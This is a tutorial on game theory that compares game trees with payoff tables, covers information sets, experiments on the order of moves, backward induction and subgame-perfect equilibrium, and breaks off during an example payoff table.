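# Game trees and payoff tables: how to model moves made in turn and moves made at once

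## The two ways of writing down a game

Game theory studies situations in which each decision-maker's result depends on what the others do. Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, describes it as a collection of models for understanding such situations. A game can be a price war or an auction as well as chess. Most of the models take one of two forms. A payoff table lists every combination of plans the players might adopt and each player's payoff from it. A game tree is a branching diagram that shows the moves in order, who makes each one, and what that player knows at the time. Textbooks also call the table the normal or strategic form, and the tree the extensive form.

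A modeller can usually write the same situation as either a game tree or a payoff table. Slantchev (2009), in the university lecture notes *Game Theory*, calls the tree a richer description and the table simpler and usually more convenient for analysis. Game theorists usually think of the table as derived from a tree.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

Suppose one firm, the incumbent, has a market to itself, and a second firm, the entrant, is thinking of coming in. The entrant can choose Out or In. If it chooses In, the incumbent can Accommodate (share the market) or Fight (say, by cutting prices below cost for a while). Writing each outcome as a pair, with the entrant's payoff first and the incumbent's second, we get (0, 4) if the entrant stays out, (2, 2) if it enters and the incumbent accommodates, and (−1, 1) if it enters and the incumbent fights.

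The two firms are the players. Out and In are the entrant's actions; Accommodate and Fight are the incumbent's. The numbers are payoffs, which represent how much each player wants each ending and need not be sums of money. Slantchev's notes assume that a player can compare any two outcomes, that a player who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and that under uncertainty the player maximises the expected payoff, which is the average weighted by probability. Because of this last assumption, the sizes of the gaps between payoffs can matter as well as their order. For example, an incumbent would choose a coin flip between 1 and 4, which averages 2.5, over a sure 2. If the 4 were replaced by 2.5, the flip would average 1.75 and the incumbent would take the sure 2.

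A strategy is a complete plan that names an action for every situation in which the player might have to move. The entrant moves once and has two strategies, Out and In. The incumbent also has two, "Accommodate if the entrant comes in" and "Fight if the entrant comes in". The incumbent has one of these plans even if the entrant stays out and the plan is never used. A strategy in this sense must cover more than an everyday strategy does, including situations that the player may think very unlikely and some that the plan's own earlier moves rule out.

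### Payoff tables and payoff tensors

With two players, the modeller gives one player the rows and the other the columns, and writes both payoffs in each cell. The entry game looks like this, with the entrant's payoff first:

| Entrant's strategy | Incumbent: Accommodate | Incumbent: Fight |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| In | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |

The two cells in the top row are identical because the incumbent's plan makes no difference once the entrant has stayed out.

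A two-player table of this kind is also called a matrix game. Games with three or more players require a payoff tensor, an array with one dimension per player. For three players, this is a stack of tables in which the first player picks the row, the second the column and the third the table.

Tensors get large quickly. If each of $n$ players has $m$ actions and everyone chooses once, there are $m^n$ combinations of actions, and each combination needs one payoff per player, so the whole tensor holds

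$$n \times m^n$$

numbers. Three players with 10 actions each have $10 \times 10 \times 10 = 1{,}000$ combinations, and therefore $3 \times 1{,}000 = 3{,}000$ payoffs. With two such players the figure is 200, with four it is 40,000, and with ten it is 100 billion. (If the players have different numbers of actions, multiply those numbers together in place of $m^n$.) In a game with several moves per player, $m$ has to count strategies, and there can be far more strategies than actions.

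Sometimes a pattern in the payoffs makes the full list unnecessary. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, one number per cell is enough. A modeller who knows of no such pattern has to fill in every entry.

### Best replies and Nash equilibrium

A best reply is a strategy that gives a player at least as much as any of that player's other strategies would, with the strategies of everyone else held fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the rest. In symbols, write $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff, $s_i^*$ for that player's strategy and $s_{-i}^*$ for everybody else's. The condition is

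$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*)$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $s_i$. No player can gain by deviating alone. The condition leaves open whether two players could gain by deviating together, and a tie between two strategies does no harm to an equilibrium.

In a small table one can find the equilibria by going through the cells. For the entry game there are four to check.

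- Out and Accommodate: the entrant gets 0 and would get 2 by switching to In. This is not an equilibrium.
- Out and Fight: the entrant gets 0 and would get −1 by switching to In. The incumbent gets 4 from either plan. Neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium.
- In and Accommodate: the entrant gets 2 and would get 0 by switching to Out. The incumbent gets 2 and would get 1 by switching to Fight. This is an equilibrium as well.
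- In and Fight: the entrant gets −1 and would get 0 by switching to Out. The incumbent would also gain, moving from 1 to 2. This is not an equilibrium.

So the table has two equilibria in pure strategies, which involve no randomising. In one, the entrant comes in and the incumbent shares the market. In the other, the entrant stays out because the incumbent plans to fight. The same method works for a tensor but takes more comparisons. With three players and 10 actions each, every player has nine alternatives to a given choice, so fully checking one cell takes 27 comparisons.

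Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; one wins a penny from the other if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ. In every cell of the payoff table, the loser would have won by showing the other side. The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over a player's strategies. If each player shows heads half the time, heads and tails both have an average payoff of 0, so neither player can do better by changing the odds.

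In 1950 John Nash defined the equilibrium and proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, provided mixed strategies are counted. Game theorists now routinely treat it as the default solution concept, as Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) note in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*. A game can have more than one equilibrium. The entry game has two pure equilibria and a whole family of mixed ones. If the incumbent plans to fight with probability $q$, the entrant gets $2(1-q) - q = 2 - 3q$ on average by coming in and 0 by staying out, so staying out is at least as good whenever $q$ is at least 2/3. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent never has to act on its plan and has no reason to change it. All of these mixed equilibria have the same result as Out and Fight.

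### Game trees

In a game tree, play starts at a single node, the root, and follows one branch at each node until it reaches an end. Every node that is not an end belongs to one player, and the branches leaving it are that player's available actions. The payoffs stand at the ends. For the entry game:

```
Entrant
├── Out ──> (0, 4)
└── In ───> Incumbent
            ├── Accommodate ──> (2, 2)
            └── Fight ────────> (−1, 1)
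```

The tree has three ends, while the table has four cells, because staying out finishes the game and the tree needs to list (0, 4) only once. The tree also shows that the incumbent chooses after the entrant, already knowing that the entrant has come in. The table doesn't show this. Both of the table's pure equilibria are combinations of strategies that the firms could adopt in the tree, but whether the tree supports both or only one depends on what the incumbent would do at the second node.

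Slantchev borrows an example from the game theorist Roger Myerson that adds chance and hidden information. Two players each put a dollar in a pot. Player 1 draws a card from a deck that is half red and half black, looks at it privately, and either folds or raises by adding another dollar. If player 1 folds, the card is turned face up and the game ends. Player 1 takes the pot if the card is red, and player 2 takes it if the card is black. If player 1 raises, player 2 must either pass, giving up the pot, or meet the raise with another dollar. If player 2 meets the raise, player 1 shows the card and the pot is awarded by the same rule.

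The draw is a chance move. Game theorists assign such moves to a pseudo-player, usually called Nature, who has no preferences and picks each branch with a fixed probability, here one half. Each branch leads to a node for player 1, and each raise leads to a node for player 2. Payoffs are net winnings. If player 1 raises and player 2 meets, player 1 gets 2 on red and −2 on black. If player 2 passes instead, player 1 gets 1 on either colour. If player 1 folds, player 1 gets 1 on red and −1 on black. Player 2's payoff is always the negative of player 1's.

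Player 1 knows which of the two nodes the game has reached, but player 2 sees only that player 1 has raised. To show this, the modeller draws a box or a dotted line around player 2's two nodes and treats them as one information set, a group of nodes that the player about to move cannot tell apart. Player 2 picks one action for the whole set and cannot meet on black and pass on red. The nodes in an information set must therefore offer the same actions. Slantchev explains this by supposing that player 2 had an extra option, "punt", at the black node only. A player who did not know the colour could not use that option deliberately, so the modeller should instead include an action called "try to punt" at both nodes, which works on black and fails on red.

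Information sets also let a tree represent choices that people make at the same moment. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), the guide to a software library for research on games, gives the example of rock, paper, scissors played on slips of paper. The first player writes down a choice and lays the slip face down, and then the second player does the same. Because the second player cannot see the first choice, the second player's three nodes lie in a single information set, and the game is equivalent to the usual one.

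A game has perfect information if every information set holds only one node, so that each player who moves knows everything that has happened so far. The entry game, chess and Go all have perfect information. Backgammon does too, because both players see the dice, which are chance moves. Poker does not, because the players hold hidden cards. Hart, in *Games in Extensive and Strategic Forms*, notes that games of perfect information, unlike games such as matching pennies, always have an equilibrium in pure strategies.

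Perfect recall is a separate condition, which requires that no player forgets what he or she once knew or did. Slantchev shows three ways a game can fail it. In the first, a player moves twice and at the second move no longer knows which action he took at the first. In the second, he cannot tell whether he has already moved, like a driver on a freeway who doesn't remember whether he has passed the exit. In the third, he once knew which of two situations he was in but has since forgotten. A game can have perfect recall without perfect information. In the card game, for example, player 2 moves without knowing the colour, but no player forgets anything.

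Perfect recall matters in practice because it simplifies how players randomise, although Slantchev says that games without it have had limited use. A mixed strategy in a tree is one random draw, before play, from the list of complete plans. A behaviour strategy is a separate random draw at each information set when play gets there. In the card game, player 1 has four plans, since he can raise or fold on each colour. Suppose he picks "raise on both" with probability 1/3 and "raise on red, fold on black" with probability 2/3. He would raise and fold with the same probabilities if he always raised on red and raised on black with probability 1/3. Harold Kuhn proved that, with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, and Sakos (2025), in *Foundations of Extensive Form Games*, treats that theorem as a central result on trees.

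The numbers in that example come from an equilibrium. When player 1 raises on every red card and bluffs by raising on a third of the black ones, three in four raises are made on red cards. Player 2 then gets $\tfrac{3}{4}(-2) + \tfrac{1}{4}(2) = -1$ on average by meeting, the same as by passing, so player 2 is willing to randomise. If player 2 meets two times in three, player 1 gets $\tfrac{2}{3}(-2) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -1$ on average by raising on a black card, the same as by folding. On a red card, raising gives player 1 an average of 5/3, while folding gives only 1. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, and player 1 wins a third of a dollar per hand on average.

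### Where the two forms came from

John von Neumann, a Hungarian mathematician, presented a theory of games to the mathematical seminar in Göttingen in December 1926 and published it in 1928. The French mathematician Émile Borel had already written about games, including mixed strategies, in the early 1920s, but von Neumann reported that he heard of this work only while correcting the proofs of his paper. The 1928 paper, which the historian Kjeldsen (2001) goes through step by step in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, already contains both ways of describing a game in some form.

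Von Neumann started from the moves. His definition of a game specifies the chance events, with their probabilities, and the events that players decide. For each decision, it specifies who makes it and which earlier results that player knows. It also includes functions that give each player's gain from the results of all the events, and the gains must add up to zero.

He then simplified this by introducing the strategy, a complete plan that covers everything a player might learn during the game, with clauses such as "if the entrant comes in, fight". The player can therefore choose the plan at the outset, without knowing which plans the others have chosen. It is as if each player gave a referee a sealed envelope of instructions and the referee played out the game. However many moves the original game had, each player now makes only one choice.

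Chance drops out too. Von Neumann merged all the chance events into a single one, with possible results $\nu = 1, 2, \ldots$ and probabilities $\beta_\nu$. If the players choose the plans $u_1, \ldots, u_n$ and chance produces $\nu$, player $m$ gets $f_m(\nu, u_1, \ldots, u_n)$. He replaced these gains by their average,

$$g_m(u_1, \ldots, u_n) = \sum_\nu \beta_\nu \, f_m(\nu, u_1, \ldots, u_n).$$

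The functions $g_1, \ldots, g_n$ form a payoff table, or a tensor when $n$ is three or more. In Myerson's card game, if player 1 plans to raise on both colours and player 2 plans to meet, player 1 wins 2 or loses 2 with equal probability, so the table entry is the average, 0. According to Kjeldsen, von Neumann meant the reduction to a table to simplify games without loss of generality, and later theorists have argued over whether it does. His 1928 proof that optimal strategies exist, known as the minimax theorem, covers only games between two players with opposed interests.

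Historical summaries often date the reduction to 1944, when von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern brought the theory to economists in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The book's opening chapter proposes games of strategy as the proper instrument for a theory of economic behaviour, to be applied to problems such as duopoly and bargaining between two traders. The book also extended the 1928 paper's treatment of information by allowing a player to have partial knowledge of an earlier move, and it gave the payoffs a firmer basis by adding axioms for utility.

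Kuhn introduced the game tree in its present form in a 1953 paper. He used a geometrical model because it "clarifies the delicate problem of information" (quoted in Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021, *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*). He divided the nodes among the players, then divided each player's nodes into information sets, with the rule that no path through the tree may meet the same set twice. This rule excludes the case of the forgetful driver. He defined a strategy as an assignment of an action to each of a player's nodes, with the same action at every node in an information set.

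In Kuhn's model, the modeller first sets the order of moves and then marks the players' information on the tree. Heymann and colleagues build on 1971 work by the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen, which starts with information instead. Their model specifies what each decision-maker knows about the others' actions, and an order of moves follows only if that information implies one. If Alice knows what Bob has done, and Bob knows nothing of what Alice does, Bob must have moved first. If neither knows anything about the other's action, the model contains no order, and they count as moving simultaneously.

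## Deciding whether moves count as simultaneous

Two moves count as simultaneous when neither player can base their choice on the other's. If Alice decides on Monday and Bob decides on Wednesday without knowing anything about her choice, game theorists treat the moves as simultaneous. *Imperfect information* (2008), a lecture outline from Open Yale Courses, states that "it is information, not time per se, that matters".

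Von Neumann and Morgenstern drew the same distinction, as Rapoport (1997) recounts in *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form*. They called priority in time "anteriority" and priority in information "preliminarity". Preliminarity implies anteriority, because a player can know about a move only after somebody has made it. The reverse does not hold, because a move can come first without anyone learning of it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern based their trees on priority in information and did not represent timing.

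Slantchev counts five ways to play matching pennies. Either player may go first with the coin visible to the other, either may go first with it hidden, or both may move at the same instant. The two versions in which the second player sees the first coin are different games. The other three are equivalent because, if player 1 cannot see player 2's coin, it makes no difference to him whether she has already put it down, is putting it down now, or will do so later without looking at his.

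### Drawing the tree

A modeller can apply the test while drawing the tree, in five steps.

1. **List the decisions.** Write down each choice and the actions available, and date it from when it becomes final. If Alice can replace Monday's bid at any time until Friday, the decision that counts is the bid that stands on Friday.
2. **Ask what each mover has observed.** Include tips from third parties, and anything the mover can work out from the options on offer.
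3. **Order the nodes.** Put each decision after all those that its mover has observed, even in part. If neither of two decisions has to come after the other, either can go first.
4. **Join the nodes that the mover cannot tell apart.** Compare the histories that lead to a player's nodes. Where the player has observed the same things in two histories, the nodes belong to one information set.
5. **Check that joined nodes offer the same actions.** If they don't, either the nodes should be separate or the list of actions is wrong.

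The first example is a sealed-bid sale of a used car worth 10 (in hundreds of dollars) to each of two bidders, Alice and Bob. The seller accepts bids of 2 or 7. The higher bidder gets the car and pays the bid, and a coin toss settles a tie. Alice mails her bid on Monday, Bob mails his on Wednesday, and the seller opens both on Friday. If both bid 2, each has an even chance of gaining 8, for an average gain of 4. If both bid 7, each has an even chance of gaining 3, for an average gain of 1.5. If only one bids 7, that bidder gains 3 and the other gains nothing.

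```
Alice (Monday)
├── bids 2 ──> Bob (Wednesday, set b)
│              ├── bids 2 ──> (4, 4)
│              └── bids 7 ──> (0, 3)
└── bids 7 ──> Bob (Wednesday, set b)
               ├── bids 2 ──> (3, 0)
               └── bids 7 ──> (1.5, 1.5)
```

Bob has not seen Alice's bid by Wednesday, so his two nodes form a single information set, labelled b. He has two strategies, to bid 2 or to bid 7. The moves are simultaneous, so the modeller could also put Bob at the root and join Alice's nodes in one information set. The game has two equilibria in pure strategies, one where both bid 2 and one where both bid 7.

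Rock, paper, scissors played on slips of paper works the same way. If the first player's slip is face down, the second player has one information set and three strategies. If it is face up, the second player has three information sets and $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ strategies, including one that always wins. In an intermediate case, the second player can see through the paper only whether the word is long ("scissors") or short ("rock" or "paper"). Rock and paper then share an information set and scissors has its own, so there are $3 \times 3 = 9$ strategies. Answering a short word with paper and the long one with rock never loses.

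Slantchev gives an example in which the second player sees the first move. Two people must share two identical, indivisible objects. Player 1 proposes to keep both, keep one, or give both away. Player 2 hears the proposal and accepts or rejects it, and if player 2 rejects it, both get nothing. Player 2 has three separate nodes, one for each proposal, and therefore $2^3 = 8$ strategies, such as accepting if offered one or two objects and rejecting if offered none. If player 2 had to answer without hearing the proposal, the three nodes would form one information set and there would be only two strategies, accept and reject.

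Slantchev draws two trees for the version in which player 2 doesn't hear the proposal, one with each player at the root, and both are correct. (Swapping unobserved moves is one of the changes that theorists formally treat as producing an equivalent tree.) If player 2 hears the proposal, the moves can't be swapped, because player 2 would have to respond to an offer that player 1 hadn't yet made. So a quick way to check whether two moves are simultaneous is to try swapping them.

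### Common errors

The most natural mistake is to assume that a player who moves later knows what was played earlier. Because Wednesday comes after Monday, a modeller might leave Bob's two nodes separate. Bob would then have four strategies, including "bid whatever Alice bid", which he cannot carry out. If he could match Alice's bid, she would bid 2 and collect 4, and the model would no longer predict that both might bid 7. A modeller can catch this error by checking, for every node that stands alone, how the mover knows that play has reached it.

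Forgetting a leak has the opposite effect. If the seller's clerk tells Bob what Alice bid, Bob's nodes should be separate, and joining them gives him too few strategies. This mistake is harder to spot because the drawing is consistent with itself, so the modeller has to go back to the situation and ask who could have told whom. If the clerk is unreliable, or Alice doesn't know whether he talks, the tree also needs chance moves. Leaks can also pass through other players' moves. Suppose Ann votes, Bob sees her vote and casts his own, and Cara sees only Bob's vote. Cara hasn't observed Ann's vote, but if Bob tends to copy Ann, Cara can still make her vote depend on Ann's. The tree has to run Ann, Bob, Cara, with Cara's nodes grouped by Bob's vote.

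A third error is to let a player act on something they haven't seen. Sometimes the modeller joins nodes with different available actions, a mistake they will find in the last step of the procedure. More often the drawing is right, but the modeller solves it one node at a time, reasoning that Bob will bid 2 where Alice bid 2 and 7 where she bid 7. That assigns two actions to one information set. Bob has to choose a single bid for both nodes, and he can only weigh them by how likely he thinks each one is.

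### When players know the order but not the moves

*Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (Capra, Holt and Lin, 2025) describes an influential 1993 experiment in which telling people who moved first changed how they played, even though nobody could see the earlier move. By the information test, it should have made no difference. Cooper and colleagues used the battle of the sexes, a game in which two people want to do the same thing but disagree about what. In a typical version, the payoffs are (2, 1) if both choose player 1's favourite, (1, 2) if both choose player 2's, and 0 each if they fail to match. When subjects moved simultaneously, play settled near the mixed equilibrium, so they often failed to match. When one player moved first and the other couldn't see the move, pairs tended to coordinate on the first mover's favourite.

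In 1990 the economist David Kreps asked whether people would play differently in two trees with the same payoff table, and whether recognisable features of the trees would explain the difference. Rapoport ran three experiments on larger groups to find out. In each, the players knew their place in the order but not what earlier players had done. If everyone treated the hidden moves as visible, they would play as people do in the fully observed game. If only some did, the results would fall between those of the observed game and the simultaneous one.

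Forty-five students at the University of Haifa played a resource dilemma in groups of five, each asking for points from a common pool. If the requests totaled no more than the pool, everyone got what they asked for. Otherwise nobody got anything. The pool held 500 points in one condition. In the others, the computer picked its size at random from 250 to 750 or from 0 to 1,000, with every value equally likely. Each student made 30 requests, with positions rotating, and learned nothing about the results along the way.

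Equilibrium requests are easy to work out for the pool of 0 to 1,000, if players maximise their average points. With hidden requests, a player who expects the others to ask for $S$ in total chooses $r$ to maximise

$$r \times \frac{1000 - S - r}{1000},$$

and the best choice is half of $1000 - S$. The five requests fit together only when each is $1000/6$, or about 167. (There are also degenerate equilibria, in which the requests are so large that nobody can ever be paid.) With visible requests, the last player takes half of what remains below 1,000. Those before do best to take half as well, so the requests run 500, 250, 125 and so on. The table compares these figures with the averages from Rapoport's students and from an earlier experiment, using the same procedure and the same student population, in which players saw the previous requests.

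| Position | Equilibrium, requests hidden | Average request, hidden | Equilibrium, requests visible | Average request, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 167 | 182 | 500 | 205 |
| Second | 167 | 164 | 250 | 170 |
| Third | 167 | 154 | 125 | 150 |
| Fourth | 167 | 117 | 63 | 115 |
| Fifth | 167 | 121 | 31 | 125 |

Early players asked for more than late ones even when nobody could see their requests, and the averages were close to those from the visible game. Neither set of averages fell nearly as steeply as the equilibrium of the visible game predicts. With hidden requests, the effect of position was statistically significant for the pool of 250 to 750, where the average fell from 139 in first position to 102 in fifth. It was not significant for the fixed pool, where the average fell from 95 to 85, compared with 157 to 71 when players could see requests. Comparing separate experiments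 gives weaker evidence than randomly assigning players to the two games would. But Rapoport points out that rotating the positions should have encouraged students to see themselves as equals and ask for equal amounts, which would have hidden an effect of order.

In half of the trials the students also estimated what the others had requested. They thought players near the front had asked for more, which fits their own behaviour. Their estimates for the players still to come did not vary with position. Rapoport infers that people were thinking about what had already happened rather than working backward from the end of the game.

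Seventy students at the Technion in Haifa each put a card in a red or a blue box, supposedly as members of groups of seven. Each student started with 20 shekels, gained 6 by choosing blue, and lost 12 if more than three cards in the group went into the blue box. Choosing red was thus a contribution to a public good that needed four contributors. If players could see the earlier choices, the first three should choose blue, so that the last four must all choose red to avoid the loss. In the four games that tested hidden order, each student had an early position twice and a late position twice.

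Students contributed in 26 of 140 decisions (19%) in the first three positions and in 54 of 140 (39%) in the last three; Rapoport left the fourth position empty. Most students ignored their position. Between the first and second games, when students moved from an early position to a late one or the reverse, 50 of the 70 made the same choice again, 15 switched in the predicted direction and 5 switched the other way. Between the last two games, the figures were 42, 24 and 4. Position had a significant effect only in the second game of each pair, so some students may have noticed it only when they had just played from the other end of the line.

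Thirty-six students at Baylor University played a three-person coordination game with three options. If all chose *a*, the three players got $10, $6 and $2. If all chose *b*, they got $2, $10 and $6, and if all chose *c*, $6, $2 and $10. If their choices differed, they got nothing. Everyone knew the order of play, which changed from trial to trial, as did the groups. Students picked the first mover's favourite option in 452 of 720 choices, or 63%, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Second and third movers did so nearly as often as first movers, even though they would have earned more by coordinating on their own favourite. Fourteen of the 36 students chose the first mover's favourite in at least 17 of their 20 trials, while others seemed to ignore the order.

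The coordination result is consistent with equilibrium theory. The game has three pure-strategy equilibria, the theory doesn't pick one, and an announced order gives people a way to settle on one. The same goes for the public goods game, which has 35 equilibria with exactly four contributors, one for each possible group of four. The resource dilemma is harder to explain this way. With a fixed pool of 500, any requests that add up to 500 are an equilibrium, so the order could have helped people choose among many, but its effect was not significant. The effect was significant for the uncertain pools, where the only equilibrium in which anyone can be paid has equal requests.

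Rapoport offers two interpretations. The first is that people use order as a cue for coordination, having learned to do so in situations where going first is an advantage. Rapoport finds this less convincing for the resource dilemma. The second is that information sets leave out part of what people take from the rules. Someone who knows that others have already moved may form beliefs about what they did, and these beliefs may depend on position in the order even though nobody has seen the earlier moves. The experiments could not settle which interpretation is right.

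### Virtual observability

The behavioural economist Colin Camerer suggested in 1997 that knowing others have moved is "cognitively similar to having observed what they did". Weber, Camerer and Knez developed this idea under the name virtual observability in *Timing and virtual observability in ultimatum bargaining and "weak link" coordination games*, a 1996 working paper published in revised form in 2004. As Capra and colleagues describe the rule, one treats every earlier move as visible and solves that game backwards from the end. If the solution is also a Nash equilibrium of the real game, the rule selects it. Otherwise, timing should have no effect. In the battle of the sexes, the rule selects the first mover's preferred equilibrium.

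Hammond (2007) reaches the same answer for that game in *Beyond Normal Form Invariance* without assuming any quirk of psychology. Suppose player 1 could speak after moving and before player 2 chooses. She could announce her favourite option, the other option, or the mixed strategy, and each announcement fits one of the game's equilibria. If player 2 would go along with any of them, player 1 would announce her favourite, because it gives her 2, while the other option gives her 1 and the mixed strategy 2/3. Both players can work this out in advance, so she need not say anything.

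Hammond's argument selects the Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game that is best for the first mover, which may differ from what virtual observability selects. In one of Hammond's examples, a third party pays $4 to the winner of matching pennies, and the players may also stand their coins on edge. If both do so, each gets $1; if only one does, neither gets anything. If the second player could see the first coin, they would win against heads or tails, so the first player would choose edge and get $1. Both choosing edge is also an equilibrium when the first coin is hidden, so virtual observability selects it. Hammond's argument instead selects the equilibrium in which both players choose heads or tails at random, because it gives the first mover $2 on average.

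Weber and colleagues varied the order of hidden moves in two other games, ultimatum bargaining and a "weak link" coordination game. In ultimatum bargaining, one player proposes a split and the other can refuse it, leaving both with nothing. Timing had only a weak effect on behaviour in both games. The researchers thought that virtual observability explained the results better than the idea that people use the first mover's advantage only to choose among equilibria.

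Capra and colleagues wanted to know whether the order of moves matters when there is only one equilibrium, a case where the original rule predicts no effect. They therefore defined a broader version, General Virtual Observability, whose prediction need not be an equilibrium of the real game. Under this version, the first mover wrongly believes that the second can see the move and will reply to it, and chooses accordingly. The second mover correctly anticipates this choice and makes the best reply.

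The experiment tested both versions on the Traveler's Dilemma, in which an airline has damaged identical antiques belonging to two travellers and asks each to claim a value. Claims ran from $4 to $8 in steps of 50 cents. Both players received the amount of the lower claim, with a $1 bonus for the lower claimant and a $1 penalty for the higher one. If the claims were equal, there was no bonus or penalty. When the other player claims more than $4, a player earns the most by claiming 50 cents less, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim $4.

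A first mover who believes that the second player can see the claim will expect to be undercut on any claim $n$ above $4, leaving the first mover with $n - 0.5 - 1 = n - 1.5$. Since the penalty is unavoidable, the first mover does best to claim $8 and get $6.50. The second player, expecting this, will claim $7.50. General Virtual Observability therefore predicts much higher claims when players move in turn, with the first mover's claim the higher of the two.

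Between September and November 2025, 108 participants at the Claremont Colleges in California played the game both simultaneously and in turn, without feedback in between. The results matched neither prediction:

| Role | Average claim | Share claiming $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | $5.94 | 26% |
| First mover, claim hidden | $5.57 | 37% |
| Second mover | $6.14 | 15% |

First movers claimed less than second movers, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100 if order made no difference. First movers asked for 27 cents less on average than they did in the simultaneous game, which moved their claims toward the equilibrium rather than toward $8. Second movers asked for about the same in both games. The evidence for the 27-cent drop is weak because its p-value of 0.041 comes from a one-tailed test in a direction that neither hypothesis had predicted, and a two-tailed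 test would give about 0.08. Capra and colleagues suggest that going first makes people examine the game more carefully. They cite a 2016 study by Penczynski, which found more sophisticated reasoning in a hide-and-seek game when players moved in turn without seeing each other's choices.

The same participants also played a trust game. An investor with $4 could pass any whole number of dollars to a trustee, who also had $4, and the experimenters tripled that amount. The trustee decided how much to return without knowing how much the investor had passed. If the return was less than twice the investment, the transfer was cancelled and each player kept only $2. In the only Nash equilibrium, both send nothing. Under General Virtual Observability, an investor who goes first should invest all $4, expecting the trustee to see it and return the required $8, while a trustee who goes first should return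 nothing. The order made almost no difference. When investors went first, they passed $1.94 on average and trustees returned $5.52. When investors went second, the averages were $1.98 and $5.37. Capra and colleagues think that concern for fairness may have masked any effect of timing, as Weber and colleagues had suggested for ultimatum bargaining.

Other explanations concern how the order of moves feels to the players. Capra and colleagues describe research by Abele and others proposing that simultaneous moves remind people of games of chance, while moves made in turn remind them of social interaction. They also report a version of matching pennies in which the player trying to mismatch preferred to choose heads or tails when going first, but to leave the choice to a random device when going second. People may be more willing to bet on something that hasn't happened yet than on something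 that has already happened out of sight.

A modeller should still join the nodes. Separating them because people react to the order would give players strategies they cannot carry out. It would also predict first requests of 500 in the resource dilemma, where people asked for 182, and claims of $8 in the Traveler's Dilemma, where claims moved in the opposite direction. To predict behaviour, it is better to keep the tree as it is and note separately whether players know the order. If they do and the game has several equilibria, the one the first mover prefers is a reasonable guess, though more than a third of the choices in Rapoport's coordination game did not match it. For games with a single equilibrium, the evidence is too mixed to support a general correction. An experimenter who wants people to play a game as simultaneous should avoid telling them who goes first.

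## Solving a game tree and testing threats

The entry game has two pure equilibria, In with Accommodate and Out with Fight. Solving the tree from its last decisions to its first, a method called backward induction, leaves only In with Accommodate.

### Backward induction

The method works on any finite tree with perfect information.

1. Find a node whose branches all lead straight to payoffs.
2. If a player moves there, choose the branch that gives that player the most. If it is a chance move, average the payoffs, weighting them by probability.
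3. Write down the choice and put the resulting payoffs in place of the node.
4. Repeat until the root itself has payoffs.

In the entry game, the modeller solves the incumbent's node first. Accommodating gives the incumbent 2 and fighting gives it 1, so the modeller writes down "Accommodate" and replaces the node with (2, 2). The entrant then gets 0 from staying out and 2 from coming in, so it comes in. The recorded choices make up a full strategy for each firm. If no player gets the same payoff at two different ends of the tree, there is exactly one solution. If a player is indifferent between two branches, the modeller has to work through both, because earlier movers may care which one the player picks.

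The equilibrium with Out and Fight fails at the incumbent's node, because once the entrant has come in, the incumbent gets 1 from fighting and 2 from not fighting. The mixed equilibria that keep the entrant out fail for the same reason. A threat is credible if the player who makes it would want to carry it out when the time came, so the threat to fight is not credible.

Hillas and Kohlberg, in their survey *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (1996), credit the German economist Reinhard Selten with the key insight that irrational expectations about each of two players can make the other look rational. An entrant has reason to stay out only if it expects the incumbent to fight, and planning to fight is harmless to the incumbent only if it expects the entrant to stay out.

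### Committing to a threat

Suppose instead that the incumbent can bind itself before the entrant decides, and that the entrant sees it do so.

```
Incumbent
├── commits to Fight ───────> Entrant
│                             ├── Out ──> (0, 4)
│                             └── In ───> (−1, 1)
└── commits to Accommodate ─> Entrant
                              ├── Out ──> (0, 4)
                              └── In ───> (2, 2)
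```

The entrant's payoff is still listed first. The entrant stays out if the incumbent is bound to fight and comes in if the incumbent is bound to accommodate. The incumbent therefore gets 4 by committing to fight and 2 by committing to accommodate, so it commits to fight. It gets twice as much as in the original tree, and no price war takes place.

The commitment has to be irreversible and visible. If the incumbent can change its mind after entry, the original tree applies again, whatever the incumbent has announced. If the entrant can't see the commitment, the moves count as simultaneous.

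Firms can rarely bind themselves outright, but they can change their own later payoffs. In the textbook chapter *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, Rasmusen (2005) uses meritless lawsuits to show how a player can benefit from sinking costs early. The same applies in the entry game. Suppose the incumbent can build extra capacity that costs 1 in every case and adds 1.5 to its payoff in a price war. After entry, it would get 1 by accommodating and 1.5 by fighting, so it would fight. The entrant therefore stays out, and the incumbent keeps 3, more than the 2 it gets without the capacity.

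### Subgame-perfect equilibrium

Backward induction as described above needs perfect information. Selten extended the idea in 1965 by working with subgames. A subgame starts at a node that is alone in its information set, contains everything that follows that node, and does not split any information set. The whole tree counts as a subgame, and the original entry game has one other, the incumbent's decision.

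A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including subgames that are never reached. Out and Fight form a Nash equilibrium of the whole entry game, but they are not subgame-perfect because the incumbent would do better not to fight once the entrant has come in.

To find these equilibria, the modeller works backward as before but replaces a whole subgame at a time with the payoffs from one of its equilibria. An example from Hillas and Kohlberg includes simultaneous moves. Player 1 can end the game at once with payoffs (5, 4), or play on. If he plays on, both players choose at the same time from this table:

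| Player 1 | Player 2: L | Player 2: C | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 8, 5 | 0, 0 | 6, 3 |
| D | 0, 0 | 7, 6 | 6, 3 |

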